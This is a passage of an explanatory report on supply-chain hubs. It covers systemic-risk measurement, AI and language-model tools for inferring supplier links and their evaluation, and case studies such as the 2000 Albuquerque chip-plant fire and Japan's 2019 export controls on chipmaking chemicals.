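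Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) found in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* that American subsidiaries of Japanese companies suffered large drops in output in the months after the earthquake. Kawakubo and Suzuki cite a 2012 paper by Leckcivilize that instead found Japanese carmakers in the United States had avoided large losses. The effects varied greatly between companies, and Honda's overseas output fell much further than Nissan's.

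The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, buyers spend a smaller share of their money on an input when its price rises, because they can switch to other inputs. If it is below 1, they spend a larger share because they still need it. At zero, they have to use the inputs in fixed proportions, as with engines and car bodies.

Carvalho and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 1.18 between different suppliers' inputs over a year. They report that Boehm and colleagues' estimates over a few months range from 0.20 to 0.62. A third study, of Indian factories over seven years, found values between 4.7 and 8. The studies define inputs differently, but it makes sense that the estimates are higher over longer periods, because a buyer has little choice while still testing a replacement part and much more once several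 suppliers have qualified.

### Why small suppliers can matter

A result published by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978 seems to imply that a small supplier can do only small damage. In an efficient economy, Hulten's theorem gives the first-order effect of a change in one producer's productivity:

% change in GDP ≈ (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in its productivity

If a chipmaker becomes 1% less productive, it needs about 1% more workers, equipment and materials to make the same number of chips. These extra resources are worth about 1% of its sales, and the rest of the economy has to do without them. This loss does not depend on how many products need the chips, because customers still get all their chips.

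The theorem fails when a plant stops completely and nobody else can make its product. Hiring more workers elsewhere does not help without a qualified production line, so customers cannot get the part. A carmaker may pay $2 for a chip because it costs roughly that much to make, but the carmaker cannot finish a $30,000 car without it.

Suppose a supplier has annual sales worth 0.01% of GDP and stops for three months. Applying the theorem to the whole stoppage gives a loss of 0.01% × ¼ = 0.0025% of a year's GDP. But if its part is essential to an industry that produces 3% of GDP, and the stoppage halves that industry's output, the actual loss is 3% × ½ × ¼ = 0.375% of a year's GDP, or 150 times as much. If customers hold one month of stock, the loss falls to 0.25%, still 100 times the theorem's figure.

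Not every small supplier is dangerous. If customers can easily leave the input out, as carmakers did with the pigment Xirallic, the loss when supply stops may be close to the supplier's own sales. To identify the dangerous suppliers, an economist needs to know who buys the input and what those buyers can do if it is unavailable.

### Hungary's index of critical firms

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, tried to make this calculation for every firm in a national network. They used anonymous value-added-tax records from Hungary's central bank. Dividing the tax by its rate gives the value of the sale, so at Hungary's standard rate of 27%, a tax payment of 270,000 forints means a sale of 1 million. They kept only pairs of firms that had traded at least twice, which left a network of 91,595 firms.

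For each firm, they assumed a rule that determines how much it can produce with the inputs it receives:

xᵢ = min[ minₖ (Πᵢₖ ÷ αᵢₖ), βᵢ + (1 ÷ αᵢ) Σₘ Πᵢₘ ]

Here xᵢ is the firm's output, Πᵢₖ is the amount it receives of an essential input k, and αᵢₖ is the amount of that input it needs per unit of output. The scarcest essential input therefore limits production. The second part covers non-essential inputs, m. The firm can produce βᵢ without any of them, and αᵢ is set so that it reaches full output when it has them all. For example, a tyre factory must stop without rubber but can keep working for a while without consultants.

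The researchers then removed one firm at a time from the network. Its customers received less, cut their output according to the rule, and passed the cut on to their own customers in proportion to normal sales. In a separate calculation, the removed firm's suppliers lost its orders and reduced their own purchases. The computer repeated these steps until no firm's output was changing by more than 1% of its original level.

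Each firm's final output, as a share of its original output, is hᵢ. It is the lower of what the firm can make with its remaining inputs and what its remaining customers will buy. The economic systemic risk index of the removed firm j is the share of all sales lost across the network:

ESRIⱼ = Σᵢ (sᵢ ÷ S) × (1 − hᵢ)

where sᵢ is each firm's original sales and S is the total for all firms.

Diem and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of 11 firms. When an essential supplier fails, its direct customer stops producing. One of that customer's buyers also stops, another loses half its output, and a firm upstream loses half its orders. If all 11 firms had equal sales, the index would be (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½) ÷ 11, or 36%. When a non-essential supplier to the same customer fails, the customer loses only a third of its output and the index is 21%.

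### Which Hungarian firms ranked as critical

The failure of any one of 32 firms, or 0.035% of the total, would affect about 23% of the network's output. The paper's 2021 preprint reports that 63 firms each put more than 5% of output at risk, and that 165, fewer than 0.2% of all firms, each put more than 1% at risk. The top 32 probably have such similar effects because their failures would spread to largely the same firms.

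The preprint reports that across most firms, size explained about 90% of the variation in the index when both were on a logarithmic scale, but that size was a poor guide among the top 32. Diem and colleagues' conclusion that size cannot explain a firm's risk is therefore true of the most critical firms but too strong as a general statement. An official who listed the country's largest companies would get a reasonable ranking of ordinary firms but could miss some whose failure would do the most damage.

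Reisch, Heiler and colleagues (2022) also found critical firms of many sizes, using a different kind of data. In *Monitoring supply networks from mobile phone data for estimating the systemic risk*, they reconstructed a national supply network from phone records and identified about 65 companies, in 22 industries, that could cause massive damage. The two studies share several researchers and a similar approach, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

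The 23% is not a forecast of lost annual output, because the steps in the calculation do not correspond to days or weeks and the method leaves out inventories. If 23% of output stopped for one month and then recovered completely, the loss would be about 1.9% of a year's output. Customers with a month of inventory might lose no output.

The index also depends on assumptions about which inputs are essential. For manufacturers and other physical producers, the most detailed version treats every input from another physical producer as essential and every service as non-essential. A factory's work gloves then count as essential, but the software service that runs its machines does not. The researchers also calculated an upper bound by treating all inputs as essential and a lower bound by treating none as essential.

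Another assumption could hide the hubs that matter most. Diem and colleagues assume that a failed supplier is easier to replace if it has a small share of its market, but they define markets by 615 industry categories. A chipmaker with 2% of sales in its category could be the only firm that makes a certain chip, yet the index would rate it as fairly easy to replace. Naka's market share was misleading in the same way.

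### What national records leave out

Tax records usually give the value of a sale but not the product, so Diem and colleagues had to assume each company makes only one type of product, which they inferred from its industry category. Japan's credit records do not even give the value of a sale. Carvalho and colleagues estimated it from national statistics on how much one industry buys from another, so a carmaker's most important and least important chip suppliers could get the same weight.

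Cheap parts can be missing from these records. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) reports that in 2017 Hungarian firms had to report only transactions with more than 1 million forints (about $3,500) in tax. At the 27% rate, that much tax corresponds to a purchase of roughly $13,000. A factory could depend on a small additive but never buy enough of it at once for the purchase to be reported.

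National records also omit foreign suppliers. A firm whose suppliers are all foreign can appear to have none in Japan's credit records. If a Hungarian parts maker used chips packaged at Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, Hungary's tax records might show a local distributor but not the plant. *Inequality in economic shock exposures across the global firm-level supply network* (Chakraborty, Reisch and colleagues, 2024) reports that rich countries expose poor countries to more risk than poor countries do in return. A poor country's tax records would therefore leave out many of the firms that put it at risk.

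Few governments have usable data even for their own economies. Every country except the United States in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has a value-added tax. But a tax authority can map supply links only if firms report whom they trade with, and many tax returns require only totals. Reisch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that firm-level supply data existed in only a very few countries. Hungary has yearly data from 2015 onwards, and researchers have also used tax records from Belgium and Ecuador and transaction data from an Indian state. Japan's best-known records belong to a private company.

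Firms at risk may not be warned even when the data exist. The researchers who identified Hungary's 32 most critical firms worked with anonymous records, so they could not tell a manufacturer whether any of those firms supplied it. One of the researchers, András Borsos, worked at the central bank that provided the data, so people inside a public institution at least knew of the method. To warn manufacturers, officials would have to match the results to company names, find out which plant was involved and what it made, and be allowed to share confidential tax information.

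## Software that infers who supplies whom

Toyota's map depends on suppliers answering questions, and national maps depend on tax offices or credit agencies sharing their records. Researchers have also tried to work out supply links without the suppliers' help. The earliest programs predicted missing links from known ones. Later ones extracted links from news articles and other text, and the newest use language models to search the web and build a map. Alexandra Brintrup of the University of Cambridge co-wrote many of the papers, including a major review of the field, so the results are less independent than a reader might assume from the number of papers.

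### Predicting missing links

In *Predicting Hidden Links in Supply Networks* (2018), Brintrup, Wichmann and colleagues tested link prediction on the supply networks of Saab, Volvo and Jaguar Land Rover. The software starts from a partial map that a carmaker might already have, with the names of some suppliers, their products and some of the links between them. It then estimates the probability that one supplier sells to another.

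Methods designed for social networks work badly on this problem. Two people with similar friends and interests may well know each other, but two very similar companies are often competitors. Brintrup and colleagues therefore used four other clues. If seat makers in the known network often buy from fabric makers, a fabric maker is more likely to supply another seat maker. If customers of one supplier often buy from a second supplier too, a new customer of the first may also buy from the second. The other two clues are how far two firms' products overlap and how many links each firm already has. The most useful clues were the number of existing links and the pairing of products, as with fabric and seats.

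To test such a program, researchers hide some known links and mix them with pairs of firms that have no recorded link. A common score is the chance that the program ranks a random real link above a random pair with no recorded link, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The review *Reconstructing supply networks* (Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2018 method a score of about 0.8. *Data Considerations in Graph Representation Learning for Supply Chain Networks* (Aziz, Kosasih and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.76 for that method and 0.877 for its own.

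In *A machine learning approach for predicting hidden links in supply chain*, Kosasih and Brintrup (2022) replaced the hand-picked clues with a graph neural network. This kind of program examines the firms around each possible link and learns which patterns usually accompany a real one. Mungo and colleagues report a score of about 0.95 for the network, but note that its predictions are harder to explain.

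Even when a program scores 0.95, far fewer than 95% of the links it predicts may be real. Among 10,000 firms with five suppliers each, only about one in 2,000 possible links exists, so even a small error rate among the other 1,999 produces far more false links than real ones. Researchers often test their programs on samples with a much higher proportion of real links, which hides this problem.

In *Discovering Supply Chain Links with Augmented Intelligence*, Gopal and Chang (2021) ran a more realistic test at the financial data company Bloomberg. They trained a graph neural network on known supply links and on companies' industries, locations, finances and competitors. Nine analysts then looked for published evidence of 180 predicted links that were not in Bloomberg's data, and found it for 37, or 21%. They found evidence for 39% of the links with American suppliers and 14% of those with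 Chinese suppliers, perhaps partly because they could not always read the local language.

Finding 37 unrecorded links was a good result, since two companies chosen at random very rarely trade with each other. But the analysts could not tell whether the other 143 predictions were wrong or were correct but unpublished. Gopal and Chang conclude that the predictions can be trusted even without published evidence, but their test does not show this.

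Link prediction also works less well on firms unlike those in its training data. Mungo and colleagues describe a program that scored above 0.75 when it was trained on some countries in a commercial database and tested on another country in the same database. Its performance fell substantially when the researchers trained it on that database and tested it on Ecuador's tax records, or the reverse. The database mostly covers large firms in rich countries, while the tax records include small firms. This is a serious weakness for finding hidden hubs, because some of them are small, little-known firms.

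### Extracting links from text

A program can also look for sentences such as "Company A will supply batteries to Company B". Mungo and colleagues describe a system that Wichmann and colleagues published in 2020, which used a neural network to classify sentences from news articles and web pages. Its F1 score was 0.72, compared with 0.38 for random guessing. This score combines precision (the share of the program's answers that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds):

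F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A later version used the language model BERT and reached 0.81. These scores measure how well a program interprets the sentences it receives, so a program with a perfect score could still miss most of a supply chain if nobody had written about it. Aziz and colleagues criticise text extraction for assuming that all purchasing appears online. Programs limited to text can also miss links shown in diagrams and parts tables, as Petrovic, Schamschurko and colleagues (2026) point out in *GenAI-Driven Approach to RISC-V Supply Chain Exploration*.

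Large language models can extract links without special training, but Zheng and Brintrup (2024) warn in *Enhancing Supply Chain Visibility with Generative AI* that a model asked directly about a link, such as whether Jaguar Land Rover buys from Aisin, may invent the answer. They used language models only to turn descriptions of companies and products into numbers, then used a separate program to predict the links.

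### Helicase, an agent system that builds its own map

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Helicase*, take a different approach to invented answers. Their system searches for evidence and records how uncertain it is about each fact. It uses four kinds of agent, each a language model with its own job:

- A planner breaks a question into smaller tasks.
- Search agents look for evidence in web pages, PDFs, spreadsheets and social media posts, running up to ten searches at once for a single task.
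- Reasoning agents compare the findings and work out what they imply.
- Coding agents add companies and links to the map and merge duplicates.

After each round, the planner starts new searches in the most uncertain parts of the map. The system stops when further rounds barely reduce the overall uncertainty, or when it reaches a fixed limit.

A language model gives each set of search results a score from 0, if they all agree, to 1, if they contradict each other. When new evidence supports a fact already on the map, the system multiplies the scores:

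new uncertainty = old uncertainty × uncertainty of the new search

If three successive searches each score 0.4, the uncertainty falls from 0.4 to 0.16 and then to 0.064. This makes sense if the searches find independent evidence, but if they all lead to copies of the same press release, the uncertainty should stay at 0.4. Long and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that someone could deceive the system by planting a false claim on several websites.

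In one example, Helicase was asked which Tesla components use lithium from Australian mines. After five rounds, it had built a map of 28 items and 45 links, running from the mines through Chinese refiners and battery makers to Tesla's factories and products. Its confidence was lower for the links between mines and refiners than for those between factories and cars, which had better public documentation.

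Long and colleagues also wrote a test of 80 questions about food, personal care, electronics and cars, in four groups of 20. Some questions needed one fact and others several, and the facts were either well documented or obscure. One obscure fact was the name of McDonald's main US supplier of potatoes for french fries. One of the hardest questions asked which Procter & Gamble hair products contained both panthenol and biotin, and which suppliers of these ingredients the products shared.

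Helicase was compared with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, and with two simpler search agents, ReAct and Tree-of-Thoughts. ReAct alternates between reasoning and searching, while Tree-of-Thoughts follows three lines of reasoning and merges the answers.

| Facts needed | Helicase | Claude Opus 4.6 | ReAct | Tree-of-Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, well documented | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
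| Several, well documented | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| One, obscure | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Several, obscure | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The scores for single facts are the share of correct answers, and those for several well-documented facts are F1 scores. In the hardest group, the score is a weighted average of the F1 for the companies and other items on the map (60%) and the F1 for the links between them (40%). Helicase scored 0.87 on the items and 0.83 on the links, for a combined score of about 0.85. It cost $0.20 to $0.45 per question.

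### How far to trust the comparison

Opus answered from memory, so its scores measure how much a language model has memorized about supply chains rather than how well it can investigate them. Long and colleagues say in one place that all the systems had the same web access, but they list Opus among the models without search and give it zero for finding sources.

Opus still beat both simpler search agents in every group. Those agents ran on a weaker model, Qwen3-235B, which scored only 0.25 on the hardest questions without search. A better model may therefore matter as much as a better search method, and Opus might have come much closer to Helicase with the same search tools. AI models have improved since this test, so newer search agents could probably do better than any of these.

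Long and colleagues' tests of reduced versions of Helicase are better evidence for its design. On the hardest questions, the full system scored 0.85, while a single agent that did all the searching, reasoning and map-building scored 0.45. Removing the uncertainty scores that guide the search lowered the full system's score to 0.73. Dividing the work among agents therefore seems to have helped a great deal, at least on these questions.

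Each group had few questions, so one answer could change a score by up to five percentage points. The perfect score for obscure single facts does not imply perfect accuracy, because a system with a true accuracy of 86% would answer all 20 questions correctly about 5% of the time. Helicase gave suitable sources for only 65% of its answers in that group, so a purchasing manager would have had trouble checking the rest.

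Another language model, ChatGPT 5.5, judged whether the answers matched the reference answers. The researchers checked its decisions on 20 of the questions and agreed with more than 90% of them, so occasional misjudgements are unlikely to explain a lead as large as 0.85 to 0.63. A greater concern is that the same team designed both Helicase and the test.

Helicase's confidence was less reliable than its answers. On the hardest questions, its average confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.25, as it would if confidence averaged 90% and accuracy were 65%. The published figure does not show whether Helicase was too confident or too cautious. In both examples that Long and colleagues describe, the map's uncertainty ended at 0.20, or roughly 80% confidence. If that was typical, Helicase was overconfident, because accuracy 25 points above 80% would exceed 100%. The measure also compares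 only averages, so even a gap of zero would not show that the facts with the highest confidence were the most accurate.

Long and colleagues say Helicase does in minutes what would take analysts weeks. Its low cost makes this plausible for a first draft, but they did not have analysts answer the same questions, so the test does not show that Helicase maps supply chains better than people do.

### A map of Chinese firms

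Fukada and Mizuno (2026), in *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs*, used a simpler method on a much larger scale. They started with 130,685 Chinese firms, 4,509 of them listed on the Shanghai or Shenzhen stock exchanges and the rest large unlisted companies. For each firm they ran five web searches, with phrases such as "major suppliers" and "key customers", and collected the top ten results. A language model then extracted business relationships from the short summaries under the search results, without opening the pages.

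The complete map has 722,115 links between 522,920 firms. For the listed firms, it contains 61,086 links, 9.3 times as many as CSMAR, a database of their disclosures. Some of this gap is expected, because companies usually disclose only their five largest suppliers and five largest customers.

Fukada and Mizuno did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra links are real. Some may be duplicates, since the software can treat two names for one firm as two firms. The language model could also label a relationship as a partnership or as membership of the same corporate group, and such links may not involve any supplies.

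The researchers recorded what kind of website each link came from. More than half of the listed firms' links came only from general media, forums, data aggregators and other less reliable or unknown sources. Without these, the map still had 4.3 times as many links as the CSMAR database. Links from company websites and official disclosures alone numbered 9,481, which is 45% more than CSMAR had. The type of website is only a rough guide to accuracy, but the method probably finds many relationships that CSMAR lacks.

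Using only the summaries also misses many links. In a trial with 100 listed firms, the summaries produced 3,488 different links, while the full web pages produced 69,024. Using the full pages meant processing 251 times as much text, which would be expensive for 130,685 firms. Fukada and Mizuno suggest using the summaries for a first search and reading full pages only for selected firms.

Huawei has the most links on the map (1,610), followed by the carmaker BYD (558). Both companies are important, but they are also famous, and suppliers like to name famous customers. Fukada and Mizuno acknowledge that the map favours firms with a large public presence. A small factory that makes an essential additive might have only one or two links on such a map, even if half an industry depended on it.

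### Scattered and unpublished information

Helicase and the Chinese map are useful mainly when the facts are public but scattered. One company may name a customer in a press release, the customer may describe its product on a website, and a trade magazine may report where a third company buys its materials. Software can gather these facts at low cost for thousands of parts, which a person could do but rarely has time for.

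Neither system can find a contract or recipe that nobody has published. Long and colleagues deliberately left such information out of their test, so even the "obscure" questions had public answers. Fukada and Mizuno warn that two firms may trade with each other even if the map shows no link between them.

In the case of the 2011 stoppage at Renesas's Naka plant, search software might have found that several of Toyota's suppliers bought from Renesas, but it probably would not have found which chips came from Naka or which production lines the customers had certified.

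Link prediction can suggest unpublished relationships because it does not need a document that mentions them. But its suggestions are guesses, which a buyer still has to confirm with the supplier or another record. A company can also help the software find more relationships by adding its own records. In *A Knowledge Graph Perspective on Supply Chain Resilience*, Liu, He and colleagues (2023) combined internal data from the German engineering company Siemens with outside sources, mainly public customs records, to map 61,234 suppliers up to tier 3.

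### Why finding links is not finding hubs

Software maps a supply chain completely only if it finds every link. If it finds each real link 85% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds all the links in a four-link chain is 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

Recognising a diamond structure is harder, because the software has to follow two chains to the same plant. If a carmaker already knows its tier-1 suppliers, the software still has to find three links in each chain. If it has an independent 85% chance of finding each link, its chance of finding all six is 0.85⁶, or 38%. The misses are unlikely to be independent, however, since a firm that keeps one customer secret may do the same with the rest. The map may then show almost nothing around a hidden hub, even if it is almost complete around well-known companies.

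Even with a complete map, the software still has to identify which suppliers are hubs. Suppose 1 supplier in 1,000 is a hub, and a test catches 90% of hubs but wrongly flags 5% of other suppliers. Among 100,000 suppliers, the test would flag 90 of the 100 hubs and 4,995 of the 99,900 other suppliers, so only about 1 in 56 flagged suppliers would be a hub. For half of the flagged suppliers to be hubs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

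Such a test would still be useful, because it would narrow the search from 100,000 suppliers to about 5,000 while missing only a tenth of the hubs. At Helicase's highest cost of $0.45 per question, asking one more question about each flagged supplier would cost less than $2,300. If this second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 1 in 4 of the suppliers that passed both would be hubs. But two programs that search the same public sources will often make the same mistakes.

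To narrow down a list of Siemens suppliers, Liu and colleagues scored each one on its number of suppliers and customers, how often it lay on the shortest route between other firms, and other measures of its place in the network. They recommended an expert review of 988 suppliers because of their high scores, but did not report how many of these turned out to be critical.

Their scores reflect how well connected a supplier is, but are a poor guide to whether another firm could replace it. A large distributor of ordinary screws might score higher than the only maker of a special resin with three customers. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by also looking for lines of business with only one supplier. This is a better clue, although the map may be missing other suppliers.

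A good overall map can also be wrong about the most important firms. Mungo and colleagues describe a study that estimated the value of transactions between firms in Ecuador. The estimates scored 0.928 against the real values, where 1 is a perfect match. But when the researchers used the estimates to calculate each firm's influence on the whole economy, the match was only about 0.5.

A map with many gaps could still reveal a hub if it contained the right links, since Mungo and colleagues suggest that researchers may need only certain key links to judge how critical a firm is. Gopal and Chang, Long and colleagues, and Fukada and Mizuno counted or scored links and answers, but did not test whether their software could identify a hub before it failed. One such test would be to give a program only the information available before March 2011 and see how highly it ranked Naka. This would require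 a model whose training data did not mention the earthquake.

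## Who gained from knowing or controlling a hub

Knowing about a dependence is useful only to those who can act on it. After a chip-plant fire in 2000, Nokia kept making phones while Ericsson lost months of production. For more than two decades, investors could have profited from supply links that companies disclosed in public reports. In 2019, Japan's government used its legal control over exports of three chemicals against South Korea.

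### The Albuquerque fire

In March 2000, lightning started a fire at a plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where the Dutch company Philips made chips for mobile phones. The fire lasted less than ten minutes, according to The Economist, quoted in *Business continuity planning*. Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones* says staff put it out before the fire brigade arrived. But it still ruined the plant's clean rooms.

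The plant's two largest customers were Nokia and the Swedish company Ericsson. Together they took 40% of its chips, and both were about to launch phones that needed them, according to a case study by Walker and Wilson. Both companies bought directly from Philips, so they already knew they depended on the plant. They still needed to find out how long it would be out of action, while its managers were promising to get production back up to speed.

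Nokia's senior managers heard the news quickly and already had a crisis plan. By the usual account, they pressed Philips for output from its other plants and got other chipmakers to produce more. Nokia lost no phone production. The technician who received the news at Ericsson did not tell supervisors until early April. Spare chip capacity was limited, so the company that asked first was likely to get most of it.

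Ericsson had no other supplier for the chips. "We did not have a Plan B", one executive told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Supply & Demand Chain Executive. The company missed months of production and lost $400 million, and its shares fell 14% within hours of the announcement. If Ericsson had reacted as quickly as Nokia, it would probably have got more of the spare chips, leaving fewer for Nokia.

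### How much of Ericsson's exit the fire explains

Ericsson later stopped making phones, and The Economist's account links its decline to the fire. But the same account puts the phone division's loss for the year at more than $2 billion. If that includes the $400 million, the fire directly caused at most a fifth of the loss. The indirect damage is harder to measure, since some customers who bought a Nokia phone in 2000 may never have returned to Ericsson.

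The fire probably hastened Ericsson's exit from phones but was not the main cause, as the phone division had other problems. According to Ericsson's history, the company was used to selling every phone it could make. When a model sold badly, people assumed the technology was at fault, and the company had to learn to treat phones as mass-market products. Technology shares also began to crash in the month of the fire, and the Nasdaq lost 37% in five weeks, according to Ericsson's *The bubble bursts*. Nokia's quick response to the fire did not secure its position for long. It lost its dominance of the phone market between 2003 and 2013, the period covered by *The curse of agility* (2021).

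*Ericsson's proactive supply chain risk management approach after a serious sub-supplier accident* (Norrman and Jansson, 2004) describes the programme Ericsson built after the fire. By about 2003 the company was mapping its suppliers and estimating how long each would take to recover and how much a stoppage would cost, much as Ford did later. Norrman and Jansson argue that a company should look for an efficient level of risk rather than the lowest possible one.

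*The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time* (Norrman and Wieland, 2020) found that Ericsson's concern with risk "slowly faded" between 2002 and 2007, as few accidents occurred and key people retired. Later accidents revived it. By 2008 Ericsson had software that could show, within minutes, which of its suppliers and their suppliers had sites near an accident. When an earthquake struck Osaka on 18 June 2018, staff had checked the company's exposure before Norrman and Wieland arrived in Stockholm for interviews that morning. Ericsson had lacked this early warning in 2000, when it still made phones.

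### Trading on news about customers

An investor can profit from knowing about a supply link without owning a factory or needing any chips. American accounting rules require listed companies to name any customer that provides more than 10% of their sales. *Economic Links and Predictable Returns* (Cohen and Frazzini, 2008) used these disclosures to test how quickly a supplier's share price responds to news about its main customers.

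"Economic Links and Predictable Returns" gives the example of Coastcast, which made golf club heads and sold half its output to Callaway Golf. On 8 June 2001 Callaway cut its sales forecast, and by the close its shares had fallen 30% in two days. Coastcast's shares did not react, and every analyst who covered the company still recommended buying them. In July Coastcast reported a loss. An investor who sold Coastcast shares short (borrowed and sold them, planning to buy them back at a lower price) when Callaway's news came out would have made 20% in two months.

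Cohen and Frazzini turned this idea into a general strategy. At the start of each month, an investor would rank suppliers by how their main customers' shares had performed the month before, then buy the top fifth and sell the bottom fifth short. From 1981 to 2004, this would have earned 1.55% a month, or 18.6% a year, before trading costs and after adjusting for the market and two other standard patterns in share returns.

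To measure how slowly prices adjusted, they compared the suppliers' immediate response with their response over the following six months:

share of the response that came at once = R₀ ÷ (R₀ + R₁₋₆)

In the month of the customers' news, the top group of suppliers outperformed the bottom group by 4.2 percentage points. Over the next six months, it outperformed the bottom group by another 2.8 points. About 60% of the price adjustment therefore happened in the month of the news, and 40% came later.

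Inattention is a plausible explanation. Fund managers who owned shares in both the customer and the supplier tended to trade the supplier's shares as soon as the customer's news came out. Those who owned shares only in the supplier reacted about three months later. Much of the profit came from bad news, so investors also needed to be able to sell short.

The profits shrank in later years. *Customer Momentum* (Pinchuk, 2023) tested a similar strategy on data up to 2018. When every company counted equally, the average return fell from 1.5% a month before 2005 to 0.6% afterwards. When larger companies counted for more, it fell from 1.3% to 0.6%, which was no longer clearly different from zero. Pinchuk thinks investors had begun to exploit the method. This is plausible because many other trading patterns in American shares also weakened after researchers published them. But the later period starts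 three years before Cohen and Frazzini's article appeared in print, so the comparison does not show whether the profits fell before or after publication. The sample is also small, and a return of 0.6% a month, if real, would still be worth about 7% a year before costs.

Knowledge of supply links may not have been the main source of the profit. Pinchuk found that the effect was two to four times smaller when customer and supplier were closer in size, which suggests that part of it came from small companies' shares following those of large ones. Cohen and Frazzini had adjusted for this tendency, but the adjustment made little difference. Ali and Hirshleifer (2018), in *Shared Analyst Coverage*, linked companies that the same analysts follow, and a strategy based on these links earned 1.68% a month. Once they accounted for this strategy's returns, the customer strategy added nothing significant.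 Investors may have been slow to react to news about related companies of any kind.

### Japan's controls on three chemicals

On 1 July 2019, Japan announced stricter controls on exports of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive film used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, which protects display screens. Exporters that had used one licence for many shipments now needed a separate licence for each contract.

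The Japanese government said it imposed the controls because South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly, but news reports described them as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. Shinzo Abe, Japan's prime minister at the time, later linked the controls to the rulings in a memoir, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*.

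Japan supplied about 70% or more of the three materials worldwide, according to the Taipei Times (2019). Its share of South Korean imports is less certain. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, put it at 88% for photoresist in 2018, 32% for hydrogen fluoride and 21% for fluorinated polyimide. But these figures are for broad customs categories, and the controls covered only some of the products in them. Asia Economy cited Korean trade association figures that put Japan's share of fluorinated polyimide imports at around 90%, even after 2020.

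Japan exported 479 tons of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in July, 83.7% less than in June, according to The Japan Times (2019). Makioka and Zhang compared these exports with Japan's exports of similar products and its sales to other countries, and estimated that the controls reduced the value of these exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter. Kwon reports in *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times* that shipments recovered to 794 tons in December, 838 times the November figure. November's total must therefore have been less than one ton.

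Exports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide hardly changed. The photoresist controls applied mainly to the type used in EUV lithography, and the controlled types made up less than 1% of the customs category by quantity. In December 2019, Japan also began allowing three-year licences for some photoresist sales.

The effect on Korean chip production is hard to see. The quantity of chips South Korea exported fell in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory chips was weak at the time, and Makioka and Zhang call the evidence inconclusive. They also estimate that imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97% in the third quarter. Chipmakers may have postponed buying machines because they were unsure of getting the chemicals, but the weak memory market was another reason to wait. Any damage did not last, and in 2025 South Korea's chip exports rose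 22.2% to a record $173.4 billion, according to AMRO (2026), a regional economic research office.

### How South Korea replaced Japanese supply

South Korean chipmakers had probably recognised the risk of this dependence by the 2011 earthquake at the latest, and had listed the materials for which they relied heavily on imports (Mizuho Bank, 2023). But importing was the most efficient option, and Japanese producers resisted making the chemicals in South Korea because they feared losing their technology. Testing a substitute also meant stopping a working production line.

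The controls made it worthwhile for customers to test Korean hydrogen fluoride. By January 2020, the Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce it at 99.9999999999% purity, and Samsung announced that September that it had begun using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production. Soulbrain needed only about six months, which suggests that a shortage of customers willing to test its product had held it back more than a lack of know-how. The government planned to spend 7.8 trillion won over seven years to promote domestic production of 100 important items, including the three materials.

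Samsung avoided Japan's export licences by buying EUV photoresist from a Belgian joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the research centre Imec, but this supplier was still partly Japanese-owned. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) reports that three Japanese companies, including JSR, still had 97% of the EUV photoresist market. Japan also still dominated the supply of dry hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers need for their most advanced processes.

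Even where South Korea replaced the Japanese product, it still depended on imports further upstream, because its hydrogen fluoride producers purify a raw material that comes mostly from China. In May 2026 that material cost about 40% more than at the start of the year, according to TrendForce's *Anhydrous Hydrogen Fluoride Supply Tightens, Raising Concerns Across Semiconductor Materials Chain* (2026). The increase began when disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz reduced the supply of sulphur for the acid used to make the material.

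### What Japan's exporters lost

Japan restored the simpler licences on 23 March 2023, according to METI, but much of the hydrogen fluoride trade did not return. Asia Economy reports that Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from more than 40% in 2018 to around 10% in 2020–2022, and recovered to only a little over 20% in 2023. Its share of photoresist imports stayed at 70–80% after 2020. SemiMedia gives a lower figure of 65.4% for 2024, down from 93.2% in 2018.

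Mizuho Bank had expected hydrogen fluoride exports to stay low, because chipmakers dislike changing a material once a production process works. The same reluctance that had protected Japanese suppliers from Korean competitors before 2019 now protected the Korean suppliers.

Morita Chemical Industries, which sent more than 90% of its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea, could not ship any there for six months, and its annual net profit fell by 90%. In Makioka and Zhang's study of Morita and three other Japanese producers, combined parent-company sales fell by about 15% between 2018 and 2021. Sales at their Korean subsidiaries were 56% higher on average in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018. This suggests that some production moved from Japan to South Korea, though the comparison does not separate the effect of the export controls from the effects of the pandemic or growing demand for chips.

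If Japan meant the controls to settle the forced-labour dispute, they did not work quickly. Japan lifted them in March 2023, after South Korea announced a plan to compensate the victims through a third party. By then South Korea had a different president, so the controls may have had little to do with the settlement.

### Knowledge compared with control

| Who could gain | What they needed besides knowledge | How long the gain lasted | What ended or reduced it |
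|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | Spare chip capacity to buy | Months | Chip supply recovered |
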